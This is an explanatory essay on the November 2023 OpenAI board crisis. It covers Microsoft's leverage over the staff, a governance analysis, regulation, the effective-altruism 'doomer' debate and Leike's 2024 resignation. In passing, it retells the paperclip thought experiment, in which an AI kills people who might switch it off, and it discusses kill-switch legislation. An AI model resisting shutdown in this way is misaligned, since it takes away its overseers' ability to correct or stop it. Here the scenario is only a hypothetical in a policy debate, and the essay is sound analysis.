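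### What Microsoft could offer

When employees leave a technology company together, they may know how to rebuild its product, but the code and computers normally stay with their old employer. OpenAI's staff were in an unusual position because Microsoft already had the right to use most of what they would be leaving behind.

In Stratechery on 20 November, Ben Thompson pointed out that Microsoft had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology, including the source code and the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Microsoft also had the computing power. It might have lacked only the people to develop the technology further, and because of the board's decision, it was about to get them. Thompson wrote that one could argue Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0".

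Nadella made the same point that week in On with Kara Swisher (2023), saying "We have all the IP rights and all the capability" and that Microsoft's customers need not worry even "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow". Microsoft was also unusually close to OpenAI's work. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Nadella testified about Microsoft's right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported.

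The staff therefore had three sources of bargaining power. They were free to leave, since California law generally does not let employers stop people from joining a competitor. They could keep working on much the same technology at Microsoft. And they had a strong reason to act quickly, because the firing had put in doubt a sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

### One employee's choice

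Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer at OpenAI holds shares worth $2 million at the valuation in the planned sale. On the Monday of the crisis, she estimates what her shares, or a replacement package from a new employer, would be worth in each of the following situations.

| Situation | Invented value |
|---|---:|
| Altman returns and the share sale goes ahead | $2.0 million |
| The board holds out, she stays and most colleagues stay | $1.2 million |
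| The board holds out, she stays and most colleagues leave | $0.1 million |
| She moves to Microsoft, which replaces much of what she loses | $1.0 million |
| She moves to another company, which replaces little of it | $0.3 million |

If the board holds out, the value of staying depends on whether her colleagues leave. If *p* is the chance that most of them do, staying is worth, on average, $1.2 million minus *p* times $1.1 million. Without an offer from Microsoft, leaving pays better only if *p* is above about 82%, but the offer lowers that threshold to about 18%. She no longer needs to be nearly certain of a mass exit before she joins it, and her colleagues are making the same calculation about her.

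Signing the letter was easier than leaving, because the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", according to the text in Fox Business. The engineer could sign on Monday and still decide to stay on Tuesday. If enough people signed, the board might give in, and she would get the best result in the table without changing jobs.

The example considers only money. An engineer who admired Altman would need less persuading to leave, while one who shared the directors' worries might stay even if it lost her money. The example also assumes the engineer trusts Microsoft to pay. The letter mentioned an assurance of jobs for everyone, which is not the same as a promise to replace their shares. If she thought Microsoft had only an even chance of replacing hers, and expected to end up with $0.3 million otherwise, the threshold would rise to 50%.

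Toner testified at the 2026 trial that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the employees' threats much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Sutskever, who changed sides on the Monday, testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. The research scientist Noam Brown, who signed the letter, had warned of the same danger at the time. In a post quoted by the Associated Press (2023), he wrote that unless Altman and Brockman came back, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

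### The price of the offer, and what it bought

Thompson's joke about getting OpenAI for nothing was popular. Eric Levitz wrote in New York Magazine that the board's actions were going to let Microsoft "effectively buy OpenAI for $0". But Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested shares, according to court documents made public in January 2026 and reported by GeekWire. That is a little under a third of OpenAI's valuation in the planned sale. The columnists could not have known the figure, but they underestimated how much Microsoft would have to pay if the staff accepted.

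Microsoft's offer was nevertheless serious. By Saturday evening, a day after the firing, its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary and planned to file them when the state office opened on Monday. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been everyone joining a competitor. He also testified, according to Courthouse News, that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI.

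All this gave Microsoft an influence it did not formally have. *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (Godoy, 2023), a Reuters report from the day of the settlement, cited legal experts who said that few people could force OpenAI to change its governance, and that Nadella was not one of them. But in the messages GeekWire describes, Altman asked Nadella and his colleagues on 21 November which new directors they would accept. Nadella turned down Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and the venture capitalist Bing Gordon. He testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire's report from the trial. He also said that OpenAI's board could have ignored him. That was legally true, but directors trying to stop their staff from leaving for Microsoft had good reason to listen.

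In an earlier column, quoted by Aspan, Levine wrote that the board "has all the governance rights, and the investors have none", but that the investors "have the money". The investors did have some governance rights, however. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, major decisions such as a change of structure or a merger needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85% at that point, so it could in effect veto such decisions, but it had no vote on who ran the company.

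### Whether a better explanation would have saved the decision

Many of the board's critics, and some of its defenders, thought the directors had made their position much worse by refusing to explain themselves. The staff wrote to the board that "you have never provided any written evidence" for the allegations against Altman, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. An entrepreneur close to OpenAI told John Thornhill of the Financial Times that the board had been "incredibly principled and brave" to confront Altman, but that people were right to attack it for incompetence. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors either, and called the affair "amateur city".

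If poor communication was the main problem, the week is weak evidence about whether boards can control AI companies. Another board with the same powers could prepare a statement, brief senior managers, choose a successor who was willing to stay, and talk to Microsoft before the staff did. OpenAI's board also had weaknesses that other companies could avoid. One, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, was that founders also served as directors and managers. Sutskever was all three, so when he changed his mind, the board lost a vote and its most respected scientist.

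But a good explanation might not have been enough, and Altman's popularity with the staff was only part of the reason. Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, thought the deeper problem was that OpenAI could not afford hundreds of top researchers or the billions of dollars needed to train new models unless it sold its technology aggressively. If the directors had clearly explained a slower strategy, many employees would have realized that they had no future at the company.

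A convincing account of Altman's conduct would probably have kept some people from signing, and it might have gained the directors enough time to negotiate. In the invented example, it would have lowered the engineer's estimate of *p*. But with a firm Microsoft offer available to her, the directors would have had to get that estimate below 18% by persuading her that nearly everyone else was persuaded too. Evidence of serious wrongdoing might have done that, but a complaint that Altman was hard to supervise would have been much less likely to work, even if true and well documented.

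### From one board to every company

Some columnists drew conclusions about companies in general. Thompson wrote that the crisis had destroyed "the myth that anything but a for-profit corporation is the right way" to organise a company. He thought self-interest aligns people better than rules in a charter. An ordinary company would have been more stable, because its directors would have wanted roughly what Microsoft and the staff wanted. But it would have given up the board's purpose, which was to stop profitable work if it became too dangerous.

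Levitz called OpenAI's plan "completely unworkable" for two reasons, only one of which depended on the firing. He agreed with Thompson that people who provide billions of dollars will have more practical authority than a board that provides none. He also argued that OpenAI could not keep the lead it was counting on to develop safety measures before less careful companies caught up. Once every large technology company understood what language models could do, a company whose board kept slowing it down was bound to fall behind. That argument would hold even if the staff had stayed loyal to the directors.

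Lee reached a similar conclusion. He expected the firing to shift power to companies such as Microsoft and Google, which "may be even less concerned about safety" than OpenAI had been under Altman. He offered no evidence that they were, but he didn't need it to make his more basic point that a company does little to slow the others by dropping out of the race.

The most detailed attempt to explain the failure came later, in the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). The title borrows the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the way market pressure makes companies abandon their social commitments. Their model was about shareholders. OpenAI had protected its board well against shareholders, but it had given shares in its future profits to employees and to its main supplier, Microsoft. The article calls such groups "superstakeholders". They want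 profit as much as any shareholder, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

The analysis is openly speculative about what happened in November 2023, and it cannot show that the employees acted because of their shares. But the weakness it identifies would exist however well the directors had written their press release. One remedy it suggests is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals, although somebody would have to measure safety, and the worst harms might appear decades after the shares had been paid out. Another is for the company to borrow from investors who want it to keep its mission, for example with bonds that it need not repay if it succeeds, and use the cash to pay staff without giving them shares. It would be difficult to find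 enough such investors to fund something as expensive as AGI.

A company may still be able to restrain itself despite these serious obstacles. The Harvard analysis mentions companies owned or controlled by nonprofit foundations, which are more common in many European countries than in the United States. Researchers have found them relatively profitable, and scholars think such ownership may help to preserve a mission. However, a foundation that owns a drug company rarely has to consider shutting it down. OpenAI had also shown restraint. Lee recalled that in 2019 it held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it was worried about deceptive and abusive text, although it usually published its research freely. But OpenAI gave up little by holding back GPT-2, and its staff did not yet have an $86 billion valuation to protect.

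The evidence therefore supports the claim that a board will struggle to impose a large loss on people it cannot do without, especially if they can do the same work elsewhere. This is narrower than Klein's claim that there is no off button. Companies can change some of those conditions. For instance, OpenAI could have negotiated a licence that ended if Microsoft hired away its staff, though Microsoft would have had to agree.

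This makes Thornhill's position more reasonable than it looked that week. He accepted that OpenAI's "kill switch" seemed to have fused, but thought it would be "a tragic mistake" to stop trying to hold AI companies' leaders to account, since American business history is full of overly powerful chief executives with obedient boards. He did not say how to fix the problem. A fix could have started with the board's power to declare that OpenAI had reached AGI. Unlike firing Altman, such a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models, but in 2023 it would have been hard to defend, and Microsoft would surely have contested it. The October 2025 restructuring moved the decision from the board to an independent panel and let Microsoft keep its rights until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

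### Leaving it to governments

Klein was somewhat encouraged by the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. It showed that the government would pay special attention to models above certain thresholds of complexity and computing power, as safety researchers had long wanted. But so far it mostly called for reports and consultations, yet some venture capitalists still accused the government of trying to "ban math". Two weeks after the order, Britain said it would not regulate AI in the short term, and France, Germany and Italy raised objections that threatened to stall the European Union's rules.

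Klein then imagined American regulators seeing something that convinced them to crack down on AI companies. They would have to act before any harm occurred, so they could not prove that it would. Their evidence might be company data that they could not publish. The companies would fight them, and other countries might invite those companies to move. Klein's example was FTX, which had gone to the Bahamas in search of looser rules. The regulators would be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors, making an expensive decision for a secret reason while a rival offered their targets somewhere else to go.

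Levitz agreed that only governments could set the pace of AI development, and was even more doubtful that they would. A country that slowed down alone would lose economic and military advantages, so the great powers would all have to agree, and each would worry that the others were cheating. Countries had banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but in that case they had a great deal of evidence. Levitz thought the fear of a murderous superintelligence came more from science fiction than from research. Readers who take the danger more seriously can still accept his explanation of why an agreement would be difficult.

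The comparison between governments and OpenAI's board is imperfect because a government is harder to escape. OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft in a week because Microsoft already had the models and the computers. An AI company moving abroad would have to find chips, electricity and data centres, which a cryptocurrency exchange barely needs. A government can also bind every company in its territory at once, whereas OpenAI's directors had no authority over Microsoft.

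If AI developed gradually, Klein thought regulators and courts could keep up, and "we're on a good track". If its capabilities kept growing exponentially, he saw no reason to believe anyone could shut the systems down once they began to slip out of control. In 2026 two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, or cut off customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis. Such a law would help with the problem Klein described only if it covered every company that held a copy of the model.

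## November 2023: columns that blamed the doomers, and columns that rejected the label

Some commentators thought the directors' beliefs explained the whole crisis. They argued that a few people frightened by science fiction had taken control of the leading AI company and nearly destroyed it, and that nobody needed to listen to such people any longer. Other writers disliked both sides and complained that the press was describing a fight between optimists and pessimists, when the two groups believed much the same things.

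### Khosla's complaint

Vinod Khosla was OpenAI's first venture investor, and his firm stood to lose badly if Altman settled at Microsoft. He disclosed his investment at the start of *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which The Information published before Altman's return. Khosla wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and their misapplication of it, could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Helen Toner's job title at Georgetown and argued that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones.

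That is a sensible rule for a venture capitalist. Someone who puts $1 million into each of ten startups can lose at most $1 million on any one founder, and will still do very well if nine fail and the tenth stake grows a hundredfold. But the rule fails if a founder's mistake could kill people who never invested, as some of the directors feared. Khosla could rely on it only by assuming that this danger was small.

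His argument about delay was stronger. If AI can provide medical care to people who have none, slowing it down will lead to deaths, and anyone who recommends caution has to take those deaths into account.

### "Doomsayers" and a "cult"

The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), written while Emmett Shear was interim chief executive, made the accusation more bluntly: "A tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI". Brad Lightcap's memo had ruled out malfeasance, and the column took this as a sign that the board's complaint about Altman's candour was a pretext, which left ideology as the motive. But Lightcap had also called the firing a breakdown in communication, which is fairly close to what the board alleged.

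The rest of the article's case was about what people believed. Shear had said he would cut the pace of AI development from a ten to a two, and had posted that he would rather see the Nazis rule the world than "flip a coin on the end of all value". But the board hired Shear two days after it fired Altman, so he had no part in that decision. Adam D'Angelo did vote for the firing, and the article never mentions him, although it claims that all the remaining directors had links to effective altruism. "Hijacked" is also the wrong word, because the directors used powers that OpenAI's founders had deliberately given the board.

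Andrew Orlowski's *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, in the online magazine Spiked, compared effective altruism to a cross between the QAnon conspiracy theory and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. Orlowski thought the movement's members won status by inventing ever more elaborate ways for the world to end. He cited an estimate that donors aligned with the movement had $46 billion available and gave away about 1% of it each year. He believed this money had shifted British and American technology policy towards an imaginary threat.

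Orlowski's theory about status deserves some attention, because if people gain prestige from alarming predictions, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. The same applies to agreement among investors and founders, who gain both money and prestige from exciting predictions. His account of OpenAI was much less reliable. He wrote that the company "was founded on the principles of EA" and that the board consisted of enthusiasts for the movement, but at most two directors fit that description.

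*AI: A Coup, a Cult, and Corporate Governance* (Stuttaford, 2023) made a more careful conservative case in National Review Online. Andrew Stuttaford called effective altruism "a cult, or something adjacent to one". Much of his evidence came from The Atlantic, which had reported that Ilya Sutskever led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burned a wooden effigy representing an unaligned AI. Stuttaford saw superstitious dread in the burning, and magical thinking in Toner's remark that AI was closer to alchemy than to rocket science. She more likely meant that engineers could build these systems without a theory of why they worked, which is a reason for caution.

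Stuttaford accepted that some worries about AI were legitimate, but thought "apocalypticism ought to have no place in a board room". He wanted AI companies to be ordinary businesses that answer to shareholders, courts and regulators, and elected governments to decide what is good for humanity. He argued that selling AI would make it safer, because wider use shows people what can go wrong and how to fix it. Many technologies have improved this way, but the process works best when faults show up early and do limited damage, so it is less reassuring about a failure nobody could recover from.

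He also doubted that OpenAI's staff were really afraid, because people who expected AI to end the world would be unlikely to threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft. But they might make that threat if they thought somebody would build AGI anyway and preferred to do it themselves.

Other writers brought up Sam Bankman-Fried. In *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, published in Fortune, Jeff John Roberts (2023) noted that this was the second November in a row in which a famous startup led by a man named Sam had fallen into crisis, and that both companies had links to effective altruism. He wrote that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the trouble at OpenAI, and predicted only that it would become even less popular. Bankman-Fried had stolen from his customers, while nobody accused OpenAI's directors of anything similar.

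### Three separate charges

These writers moved freely between three claims: that the directors were incompetent, that their movement is a sect, and that AI does not threaten humanity. Readers could easily think that evidence for one supported the others.

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, made a good case that the board was incompetent in a Financial Times guest essay, *The 'AI doomers' have lost this battle*. He pointed out that OpenAI had gone through four chief executives in five days, counting Altman twice, and that the board had never explained its accusation. He also thought the directors had brought about what they feared. Hundreds of companies had built products on OpenAI's models, and the crisis sent them looking for alternatives, including open-source models that nobody controls. Evans expected AI to "move faster and be more dispersed and less controlled" as a result.

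Evans did not give a verdict on the danger itself, although his headline sounds like one. He thought people who called AGI both close and dangerous were sincere, but he said nobody could tell whether they were right. Apollo engineers knew how far away the moon was, whereas AI researchers have no comparable measure of the distance to AGI, so worrying about it might be like looking at a biplane in the 1920s and fearing it would go into orbit. He thought that whether to worry under such uncertainty depended on how a person instinctively feels about risk.

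Evans did suggest one connection between the directors' failure and their fears. Critics had long said that the doomers overrated what one clever program and a few brilliant engineers could do because they did not understand how power works in complicated human societies. Evans thought the directors had just proved the critics right. But the directors misjudged how much power Altman had over them, which he had because he could count on loyal staff, money and Microsoft's computers. Their mistake is weak evidence about what a very capable AI system could do if it gained access to similar resources.

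If effective altruism is a sect, agreement among its members should count for less. A hundred people who learned an idea from the same few teachers, and who live and work together, provide much less evidence for it than a hundred who reached it independently. But the label is a poor reason to dismiss the idea that AI could cause extinction, which also had supporters outside the movement. In May 2023, about 350 AI scientists and executives, including people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a statement that AI posed a "risk of extinction". Stuttaford recalled that Altman had called effective altruism "incredibly flawed", but Altman also signed the statement, endorsing the same warning as the people who fired him.

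Max Read, in *The end of business-class AI doomerism*, gave reasons to discount the executives' warnings of extinction too. He argued that the warnings advertised the power of their products and helped them recruit researchers who believed in the danger. They also drew attention away from specific complaints about existing systems and supported regulations that would protect established companies. Read thought the crisis had made such talk a liability, and doubted that Altman would sign another statement like the one on extinction. He also hoped that people who played with chatbots would stop fearing them, which is plausible, although people learn little about future chatbots from using a current one.

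Showing that the danger is imaginary requires evidence about the technology. Orlowski offered some when he put the likelihood that "a dysfunctional product like ChatGPT" threatens humanity at nil. Few people disagreed with him about ChatGPT. The New York Times report that Stuttaford quoted described a community that thought current AI could not destroy humanity but more powerful systems might. Orlowski's disagreement with that community was about how far the technology would develop, and he offered little on that question beyond calling the idea science fiction.

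To see how far the crisis should have changed anyone's mind, suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% (the numbers here are invented). A botched firing is evidence against the danger only if directors are more likely to botch a firing in a world where AI is safe. If the chance of that is 30% whether or not AI is safe, her estimate should stay at 10%. If she had instead started at 5% and doubled her estimate because she trusted effective altruists' judgment, losing that trust would be a reason to move some of the way back to 5%, but not to go lower. Columnists who treated the week as proof that the fear was baseless were in effect asking her to go to zero. In May 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen made a different claim, that the safety movement was dead.

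### Who on the board was an effective altruist

Semafor had reported that three of the six board members had "deep ties" to effective altruism, naming Toner, Tasha McCauley and D'Angelo, and that Sutskever was generally sympathetic. It concluded that the movement's followers were more effective on message boards than in boardrooms. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the next day in his newsletter, Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*

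Lovely agreed about Toner and McCauley but thought the evidence that D'Angelo was an effective altruist was flimsy. None of the long-standing effective altruists he asked considered D'Angelo one of them. Lovely found 87 mentions of Toner on the movement's main online forum, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. He also questioned whether thinking AI could cause extinction was enough to make Sutskever a sympathiser, since that standard would include Alan Turing, who worried about superintelligent machines decades before the movement existed.

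The table sets out the ties of the four directors who voted for the firing, as they stood in November 2023.

| Director | Known ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation aligned with the movement; spoke at its conferences; on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Tasha McCauley | On the UK board of Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the movement; on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
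| Adam D'Angelo | Had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy; on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana |
| Ilya Sutskever | No known formal tie; shared the fear of misaligned AI |

A comment on the movement's own forum, under *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, likewise listed two of the four directors as associated with effective altruism. Shortly before the crisis, OpenAI had told the news site VentureBeat that none of its directors were effective altruists. Lovely considered this plainly false. Toner might have defined the term differently. In a Wall Street Journal interview, syndicated as Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, she said the community had "changed quite a lot since 2014, as have I".

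Effective altruism's place on the board was linked to Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI. Toner took over her seat in 2021 from Holden Karnofsky, her former manager and a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. He had joined the board after the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million, according to The Daily Beast. Without Toner and McCauley there would have been no majority for firing Altman, so critics were right that effective altruism helped make the decision possible. But the two also needed the votes of both D'Angelo and Sutskever, and a theory about the movement's beliefs has to explain why those two agreed. One possible explanation is distrust of Altman. *Helen Toner ex-OpenAI board member* quotes Toner's 2024 accusation that he had withheld information from the board for years.

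Lovely also thought inexperience was a poor explanation, because D'Angelo and Sutskever had each co-founded a company worth billions and held a senior job there. He did criticize the movement for relying too much on heroic individuals and too little on institutions that could survive a bad one, with Bankman-Fried as the obvious example. He also pointed out a parallel that Roberts had missed. In 2018, early employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm who were aligned with effective altruism tried to force him out for dishonesty and recklessness, but they lacked the power to do it and resigned. If that episode resembles OpenAI's crisis, the effective altruists in it are the people who tried to remove a chief executive they distrusted.

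Lovely added that Semafor had not told readers about its own connection to Bankman-Fried, who had supplied $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch.

Other people's dislike of effective altruism may also have contributed to the crisis. According to press reports discussed on the forum under *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, OpenAI executives had talked before the firing about removing directors linked to the movement, because they did not want the press to paint the company as "a bunch of effective altruists". The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, drawing on a 2025 book by Keach Hagey, reports that the investor Peter Thiel told Altman at a dinner shortly before the crisis that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff".

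Thiel was presumably exaggerating, but half of OpenAI's 770 employees would be 385 people. By the end of that Monday, only 23 had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return. If Thiel was even roughly right, most of the employees who feared AI sided with Altman, so that fear did not determine which side people took.

### The Economist's two camps

The best-known description of the crisis as a clash of beliefs came from The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* (2023), a news analysis first published on 19 November. It divided Silicon Valley into "doomers", who wanted stricter AI regulation, and "boomers", who wanted lighter rules. It linked the doomers to effective altruism and the boomers to effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, whose most prominent supporter was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

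Journalists were already making a similar distinction. Fortune (2023) mentioned a split between "accelerationists" and "doomers" the day before, in an article comparing Altman's firing with Steve Jobs's departure from Apple. On 19 November, a second Fortune article presented Andreessen's recent manifesto, which begins "We are being lied to", as the accelerationists' answer to the doomers.

The Economist added a commercial explanation. It observed that the doomers tended to be well-funded companies with an early lead, which kept their models private, while the boomers were more often smaller companies that were trying to catch up and preferred open-source software. Strict rules would suit the leaders because newcomers would find them harder to meet. Open-source models would suit the challengers and their venture-capital backers because they could build on the technology without paying to develop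 it. It also noted that none of the companies behind the extinction statement had paused its own work on more powerful models.

The commercial test helps explain lobbying, but it explains the firing badly. It puts everyone at OpenAI with the doomers, since the company was ahead of its rivals and kept its best models private. The directors and Altman had the same market position and still fell out. The Economist acknowledged that Altman seemed to sympathise with both groups, and that Meta, a giant company that gave its models away, did not fit either camp neatly.

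The division still spread quickly. The South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily soon repeated it in *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*. The Free Press described an ideological contest for the soul of Silicon Valley, with effective altruists on one side, and Prospect introduced the crisis as an apparent debate between two rival schools of thought. Crikey, an Australian news site, argued convincingly that the division was popular because hardly anyone knew why the board had fired Altman, so analysts fell back on context and "jemmied" the event into an existing fight between optimists and doomers.

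The labels also made moderate positions hard to see. Matthew Yglesias complained about this the following summer in *What the AI debate is really about* (2024). He pointed out that relatively few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed. He compared them to supporters of utility regulation, whom nobody calls "electricity doomers" even though an unregulated electricity market would pollute and kill people.

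### Two sects with one creed

Some writers accepted that there were two camps but joined neither. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, compared them to rival sects in a guest essay for The Economist, which he republished as *The Singularity is Nigh!* He traced both to a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years and that ordinary human history would then end. Optimists such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil looked forward to immortality. Yudkowsky feared extinction and founded the "rationalist" movement to prevent it by improving human reasoning. Farrell saw Andreessen's manifesto, in which the words "we believe" appear 113 times, as a creed for worshippers of progress.

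Farrell's history explains why the two sides used much of the same vocabulary and hated each other so much. It cannot show that either side is wrong, because an idea can begin in science fiction and still be correct. A reader commenting on the republished essay made the related objection that Yudkowsky's lack of formal training and his Harry Potter fan fiction had no bearing on his arguments.

Farrell's stronger point was that the argument between the sects drew attention away from other subjects. The British government's AI summit at the beginning of November concentrated on extreme risks and AI's promise, and left most other questions to side events called the AI Fringe. At the same time, the technology researcher Rachel Coldicutt was organising a "Fringe of the Fringe" to discuss power, transparency and the communities AI affects. This is decent evidence for Farrell's point at one important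 meeting, though it is harder to know whether ministers would otherwise have spent the time on Coldicutt's subjects.

Some news analysts used Farrell's ideas to explain the outcome at OpenAI. Axios' *How OpenAI is testing tech's shibboleths* quoted his description of AI's "syncretic religion" and suggested that grand beliefs about saving the world help companies hire researchers by flattering them. Keeping those researchers takes money, and Altman had given them valuable stakes in the company.

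Gina Helfrich, who manages a technology ethics programme at the University of Edinburgh, rejected the choice between The Economist's labels. In *Casting new light on the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'*, she argued that both camps believed AGI was imminent, while she thought it was a long way off. She wanted regulators to concentrate on harm that AI was already doing, such as psychological damage to low-paid workers who screen out disturbing material, biased results, and the models' water use and carbon emissions.

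The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow agreed, in ruder terms, in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*. He thought expecting a next-word predictor to become a superior being was like breeding ever faster horses in the hope of getting a locomotive. Citing the technology critic Molly White, he argued that the two camps looked different only to people who shared their strange belief.

Helfrich and Doctorow were right that the opposing sides at OpenAI shared this belief. It describes The Economist's boomers less well, since many of them were defending open-source software, which didn't require expecting AGI soon. Both critics also relied on a forecast. Doctorow's horse analogy and Helfrich's confidence that AGI was nowhere close have become less convincing as language models have improved. Doctorow also made the fear sound more mystical than it is by writing as though a machine would have to become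 conscious, when it would need only a goal and great ability. In the paperclip story that Helfrich retold, an AI with the single goal of making paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because it can use their atoms.

Their concern about present harm does not depend on any forecast, because an overworked content screener suffers whether AGI arrives in two years or never. Helfrich's priorities would need more defence if AGI were close, but some policies can help both people who worry about extinction and people who worry about bias. Biden's executive order, for example, required companies building the largest models to share their safety test results, which could help both groups, depending on which tests the rule covers.

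### Malik and Gurri on who is in charge

In his Observer column, Kenan Malik urged readers to worry less about rogue machines than about the people who control AI, who could use talk of future dangers to distract from current problems. He also warned that many attempts to regulate disinformation, one of those current problems, end up giving technology companies more power to police what the public says.

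Malik developed the argument in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology* in March 2024, after Elon Musk sued OpenAI and the company published some of its founders' old emails. In one, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced. After ChatGPT's release, Sutskever had defended the secrecy around OpenAI's models as a way to keep them from people who would use them to do great harm. Malik concluded that fear of the technology had become a cover for avoiding scrutiny. The emails show that the founders had planned to become more secretive long before they had a product to protect. This doesn't prove that the fear was insincere, because a company can be afraid of misuse and also find it convenient that nobody outside can inspect its work.

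Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, has since made a similar complaint about belief in superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he accused the people behind a hacking test of negligence and suggested they had probably excused it to themselves because they thought they were working towards something far grander.

Malik's question about control would still matter if the people he criticised were right about AI's power. An AI that reliably followed instructions would make whoever gave them very powerful, so OpenAI's directors had a reason to care who ran the company even if they never expected AI to escape human control.

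Martin Gurri, a former CIA analyst, joked about how little divided the two sides. In *The Fifth Wave*, an essay for the Mercatus Center, he described a struggle between people who believed AI was "a terrifying threat to humanity", meaning Altman and his allies, and a board that believed it was a "super terrifying" one. Evans had made much the same point, writing that people who wanted to slow down and be careful had mounted a coup against people who wanted to speed up and be careful. Whether to speed up or slow down may be the most important decision there is for anyone who thinks AGI is both close and dangerous, even though the difference looks small from outside.

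Gurri rejected the fear that both sides professed. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at "approximately 0, rounded to the nearest millionth of a percent", or less than one in 200 million. He argued mainly that eight billion people spread over six continents are hard to wipe out, and that they would see any danger coming and deal with it. If a machine tried to turn them into paperclips, he thought, they would switch it off, as the astronaut does to HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He was more worried that frightened governments would surround AI with so many checks that society came to resemble an American airport.

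Humans are numerous and widely spread, which is a fair reason to think extinction is less likely than smaller disasters. But putting the odds at one in 200 million requires near certainty that people will notice the danger in time and agree to act on it. Gurri expected companies to shut down any threatening system for fear of a scandal, and they probably would if the threat were obvious. When it isn't, people may disagree about whether to act, as they had just done at OpenAI, where the directors thought they had seen enough to act against the chief executive and almost everyone else at the company wanted him back.

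## May 2024: the resignations read as a warning from inside

By May 2024 the directors who fired Altman had still not told the public what he had done wrong. Jan Leike resigned that month and explained within days that he had left over safety concerns. Commentators who had spent November guessing at the board's motives now had a public warning from a senior employee that OpenAI was neglecting dangers it claimed to take seriously, though they still had to work out what the warning proved and how strongly.

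### What Leike and Sutskever said

Leike wrote in his thread of 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, also quoted his remark that a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over priorities had reached "a breaking point". Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

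Leike wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a timeline, reproduces his list of priorities, which included security, monitoring, resistance to deliberate attacks, effects on society and superalignment. Most of these are ordinary concerns for a company with millions of customers, so a reader could share his complaint without believing that AI might cause extinction. He did not name Altman, describe a secret breakthrough or call any existing model unsafe. He ended by telling the employees who stayed that they could still change the company's culture.

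Sutskever's farewell was friendly, and he wrote that his next project was "very personally meaningful" to him. Of the two men, only Jan Leike complained, which makes it harder to count both exits as protests.

Sutskever may have known less about how OpenAI was treating the team. Kahn's sources said that after November he had no access to the team's work and no part in running it. He also had a personal reason to leave, since he had voted to fire Sam Altman, who was now his boss again. His exit is therefore weaker evidence than Leike's of how OpenAI treated safety research in 2024.

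### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

On the day of Leike's thread, Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), which helped to explain why so few former employees had criticised OpenAI. Piper reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

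Kelsey Piper's article combined reporting with opinion. She argued that OpenAI could not have cared much about outside oversight if it stopped the people who knew most about the company from talking.

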